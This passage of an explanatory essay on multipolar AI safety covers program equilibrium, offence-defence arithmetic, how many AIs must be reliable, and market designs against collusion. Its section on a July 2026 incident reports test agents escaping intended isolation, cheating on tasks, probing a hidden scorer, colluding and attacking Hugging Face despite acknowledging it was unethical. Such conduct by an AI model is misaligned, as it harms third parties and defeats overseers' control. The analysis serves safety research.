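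Now suppose each player sends a program to play the game, and the programs can read each other before choosing. The first player sends a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The second player can send a copy and get 2, or send something else and get at most 1, so both players cooperate without having to trust each other or threaten punishment. More flexible programs could look for a proof that the other will cooperate instead of requiring identical code.

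Foresight thinks such tools might support high-stakes agreements, even between states, because each party could test in advance whether the others would comply. Today's AI models are badly suited to this. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, and a dishonest party could show one model and run another. The technique would work just as well for AIs cooperating against people.

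### Making defence cheaper than attack

All these proposals are more promising if defense takes fewer resources than attack. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses the term "defensive acceleration" for speeding up protective technologies, especially ones that do not require central control. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Bostrom also considers much stronger policing and global governance, which supporters of defensive acceleration generally want to avoid.

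Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann had explored many of the same themes in a book, which Duettmann later updated and simplified as *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024). They want to extend the institutions that let people cooperate voluntarily, such as contracts and rights, to include AIs. The chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, discusses a takeover scenario by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI breaches computer systems. It also considers whether secure computers would be enough for a cooperative future, given that AIs may pursue very different goals. Secure computers would not stop a physical attack, which is the subject of another chapter, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*. That chapter proposes "multipolar active shields" rather than a shield controlled by one power.

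In the nearer term, the post suggests requiring the US National Security Agency to tell American companies about the flaws it has found in their software, and having companies pay rewards for flaws that AI systems discover. Foresight offers between $3 million and $5 million a year in grants for secure AI and related brain research, a tiny fraction of what the leading companies spend on making AI more capable.

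Small efforts at cyberdefense may achieve very little. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that if an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a system, they will rarely find the same one, so the attacker usually gets in. A defender who finds nearly all the flaws is much safer. If an attacker finds ten flaws at random and the defender has already repaired 90% of all the flaws, the chance that all ten have been repaired is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the defender has repaired 99%, the chance is about 90%.

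They also model the contest as a matter of time. The first powerful AI defeats the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than its lead plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lead is 51, the attack comes one day before the defence is ready, and only one AI remains. If both have less access to computers and all preparations take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the defence takes 75 and is ready on day 126. Slowing both sides equally helps the defender here because the lead stays the same.

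### More than one attempt

If no AI can quickly defeat the others, people do not have to make the first one perfectly safe. Developers could study a flawed system and do better with the next, whereas a mistake in a singleton's goals could be permanent. The history of language models favours this approach. Almost nobody in 2015 foresaw a system like GPT-4, and researchers then would almost certainly have failed to design a way to control it. After several years of trial and error with earlier models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

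Being first would also matter less. A company a few months behind might lose customers, but it would keep its independence, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. One dangerous AI would not necessarily be a catastrophe either, since societies already contain criminals and usually manage to restrain them.

This comparison works because most people are not criminals and one criminal can do only limited damage. Neither is certain to be true of AIs. Learning from failure also requires people to recognise that a system has failed, which would be difficult if the system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

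### What share of AIs must be reliable

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a great many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

Whether a tenth is enough depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose that it takes *k* reliable AIs to contain one unreliable AI of equal power. The share of AIs that must be reliable is then

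*k* / (*k* + 1)

Having a tenth of the AIs be reliable is enough only if each reliable AI can contain nine unreliable ones. If reliable and unreliable AIs are evenly matched, half must be reliable, and if it takes nine reliable AIs to contain one unreliable one, 90% must be. If a single AI could release an unstoppable pathogen, all of them would have to be reliable.

Whether the AIs fail independently also matters. The table compares two cases with 100 AIs, each with a 90% chance of being reliable. In the first, the AIs fail independently, while in the second they are all copies of one model, so either all are reliable or none is.

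| Reliable AIs needed to contain one unreliable AI | Share that must be reliable | Chance of reaching that share: independent AIs | Chance of reaching it: copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| 19 | 95% | 6% | 90% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that diversity is not always safer. With independent designs, it is very likely that most AIs will be reliable and that a few will go wrong. Independent designs are therefore a good choice only if the majority can contain the rest. Somebody who thinks attack will be far easier than defence has a reason to prefer one carefully tested design. Real AIs would fall somewhere between the two cases, since competing companies use similar methods and much of the same data.

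A balance of power among unreliable AIs would not protect people by itself. Two AIs might deter each other from attacking and still agree that protecting humanity was not worth a war. A reader of Foresight's post suggested that people could tip the balance between two well-matched superintelligences by siding with the better one. That might work while people controlled something the AIs needed, such as power stations or chip factories.

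Even a safe share might shrink, because an AI that spends some of its resources on people has less left for growth than one that does not. Suppose reliable AIs begin with 99% of all AI power and spend 5% of their resources on people, so they grow at 95% of the others' rate. Their share will fall to 90% after the others have doubled about 69 times, or about 17 times if the reliable AIs spend 20%. Seventeen doublings take 17 years if the others double yearly, and less than a year and a half if they double monthly. AIs that learn from one another could also drift away from their original values, and most random changes would make them care less about people.

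This is the same kind of pressure that produces Assadi's evolutionary future. It weakens the case for second chances, because developers could learn how to build a reliable AI and still find it too uncompetitive for anyone to run. Laws or customer demand could favor reliable AIs enough to offset their disadvantage, but someone would have to enforce the laws.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents had an unplanned opportunity to restrain one another. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate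 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them if the cheating was visible. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

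Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the agents "didn't free ride". Free riding is one of the usual limits on a conspiracy, since each member would rather let somebody else take the risk.

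The attack is strong evidence against assuming that a large number of AIs will police themselves. The agents developed some of the tools for cooperation that Foresight hopes AI will provide, but the tools made them better at cheating. They divided up the work, adopted signals for vetoing one another's actions and, after some cases of impersonation, began signing their messages.

But all the agents came from one developer, so this did not test a world of rival AIs. About 95% were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and a common obstacle, and none worked for anyone the attack would harm. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behavior. The incident resembles the table's last column, in which copies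 fail together. It is weak evidence about whether an AI employed to protect Hugging Face would have joined the attackers.

The figure of over 90% also covers only agents already using the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared there. Many of them may not have found the board, so their absence is not evidence of restraint.

Institutions did somewhat better than the agents. OpenAI had shut down an earlier message board on 6 July, but other agents created new ones two days later. Many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It had its own systems to protect, and the investigators took no payment from OpenAI. Organisations with different interests can restrain one another even when their AIs do not, though here they acted after most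 of the damage was done.

Wijk and colleagues also had trouble using AI to check AI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no lies but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A model of unrelated design would have been a better choice, although it might also have made mistakes.

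Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the known cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. These are her personal judgements, and the forecast depends on further rapid progress. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and that communication and concealment helped them do it. That may be right, but the agents still helped one another cheat instead of restraining one another.

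### Preventing collusion

Cutting off communication would not be enough to prevent collusion. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without exchanging messages. AIs might settle on other harmful strategies in the same way.

One proposal is to make agents deal with one another in a controlled market. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its actions. Automatic brakes would slow or stop trading if activity surged. Agents would have to meet minimum safety standards to enter, and independent people would monitor the market with the help of AI. Outside the market, there would be legal liability, insurance and international standards. Safety certificates that let an agent charge more, and taxes on harmful behaviour, would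 help stop careless agents from driving out careful ones.

The argument for this design is that transactions between agents are easier to observe and regulate than the internal workings of one very capable AI. The design also has several layers of protection. If each of four layers missed 10% of dangerous cases, and their failures were independent, only 0.01% would get past all four. But if every layer missed the same cases, 10% would get through. Collusion between AIs could cause such a shared failure, especially if the AIs doing the monitoring joined in.

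One proposed deterrent is a deposit that an agent loses if it behaves dangerously. Suppose an agent gains *G* by colluding undetected and loses a deposit *S* if someone catches it, which happens with probability *q*. Collusion does not pay if

*S* > *G*(1 − *q*) / *q*

If monitors catch one case in ten, the deposit must be more than nine times the possible gain. This calculation assumes that each agent cares about its own losses, but some of the Hugging Face agents were willing to fail for the benefit of the group. A penalty on the owner would be more dependable, since companies care about losing money.

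Monitors could look for groups of agents that work together unusually closely. This might have helped in July, when one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents investigators sampled had received work traceable to it. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend keeping the exact triggers for intervention secret, because agents would learn to stay just below a known limit. But secrecy can give agents a reason to probe the monitoring system, and the July attack began largely as an attempt to learn about a hidden scorer.

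*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. No such economy could be both useful and completely separate from the rest of the world, because the agents' work has value only if some of it reaches people. Human approval of important actions would help, but agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people responsible. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, so the framework is closer to a research programme than a finished defence.

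### Whether the rules would need a singleton

Someone would have to keep the register of identities, hold the deposits and be able to halt the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or a network of AIs might capture it. Whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

One view is that only a singleton could enforce such rules. An AI that broke them could move to a country that did not apply them and attack everyone else from there. The enforcer would therefore need power over every state as well as every AI, which would make it a singleton even if it governed many AIs.

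Others think many authorities could share the work of governing AGI. Each government could police the AIs on its own territory and block dangerous ones from abroad. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several independent overseers, with licensed auditors and insurers competing to certify agents. Airlines and banks already follow international standards without a world government, though some countries enforce them much better than others.

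Which view is right depends on the same number, *k*, that determines how many AIs must be reliable. An enforcer only has to be able to defeat those who break the rules, not everyone, as a singleton must. Suppose that rule-breakers control 10% of all AI power. If *k* is 1, enforcers need only match that power, so a coalition with another 10% can contain them. The remaining 80% can stay independent and restrain the coalition if it abuses its position. If *k* is 9, containing the rule-breakers takes all of the other 90%, acting together every time. An alliance that large and dependable would effectively be a singleton. If *k* is higher still, no alliance would be strong enough, and the rules would have to prevent dangerous AIs from being built.

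Nobody knows what *k* will be for advanced AI, and it probably varies with the kind of attack. Companies can distribute a software fix around the world within hours, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months. Many authorities might therefore be enough to contain AIs that attack computers, but too few or too slow to contain one that could design a pandemic pathogen.
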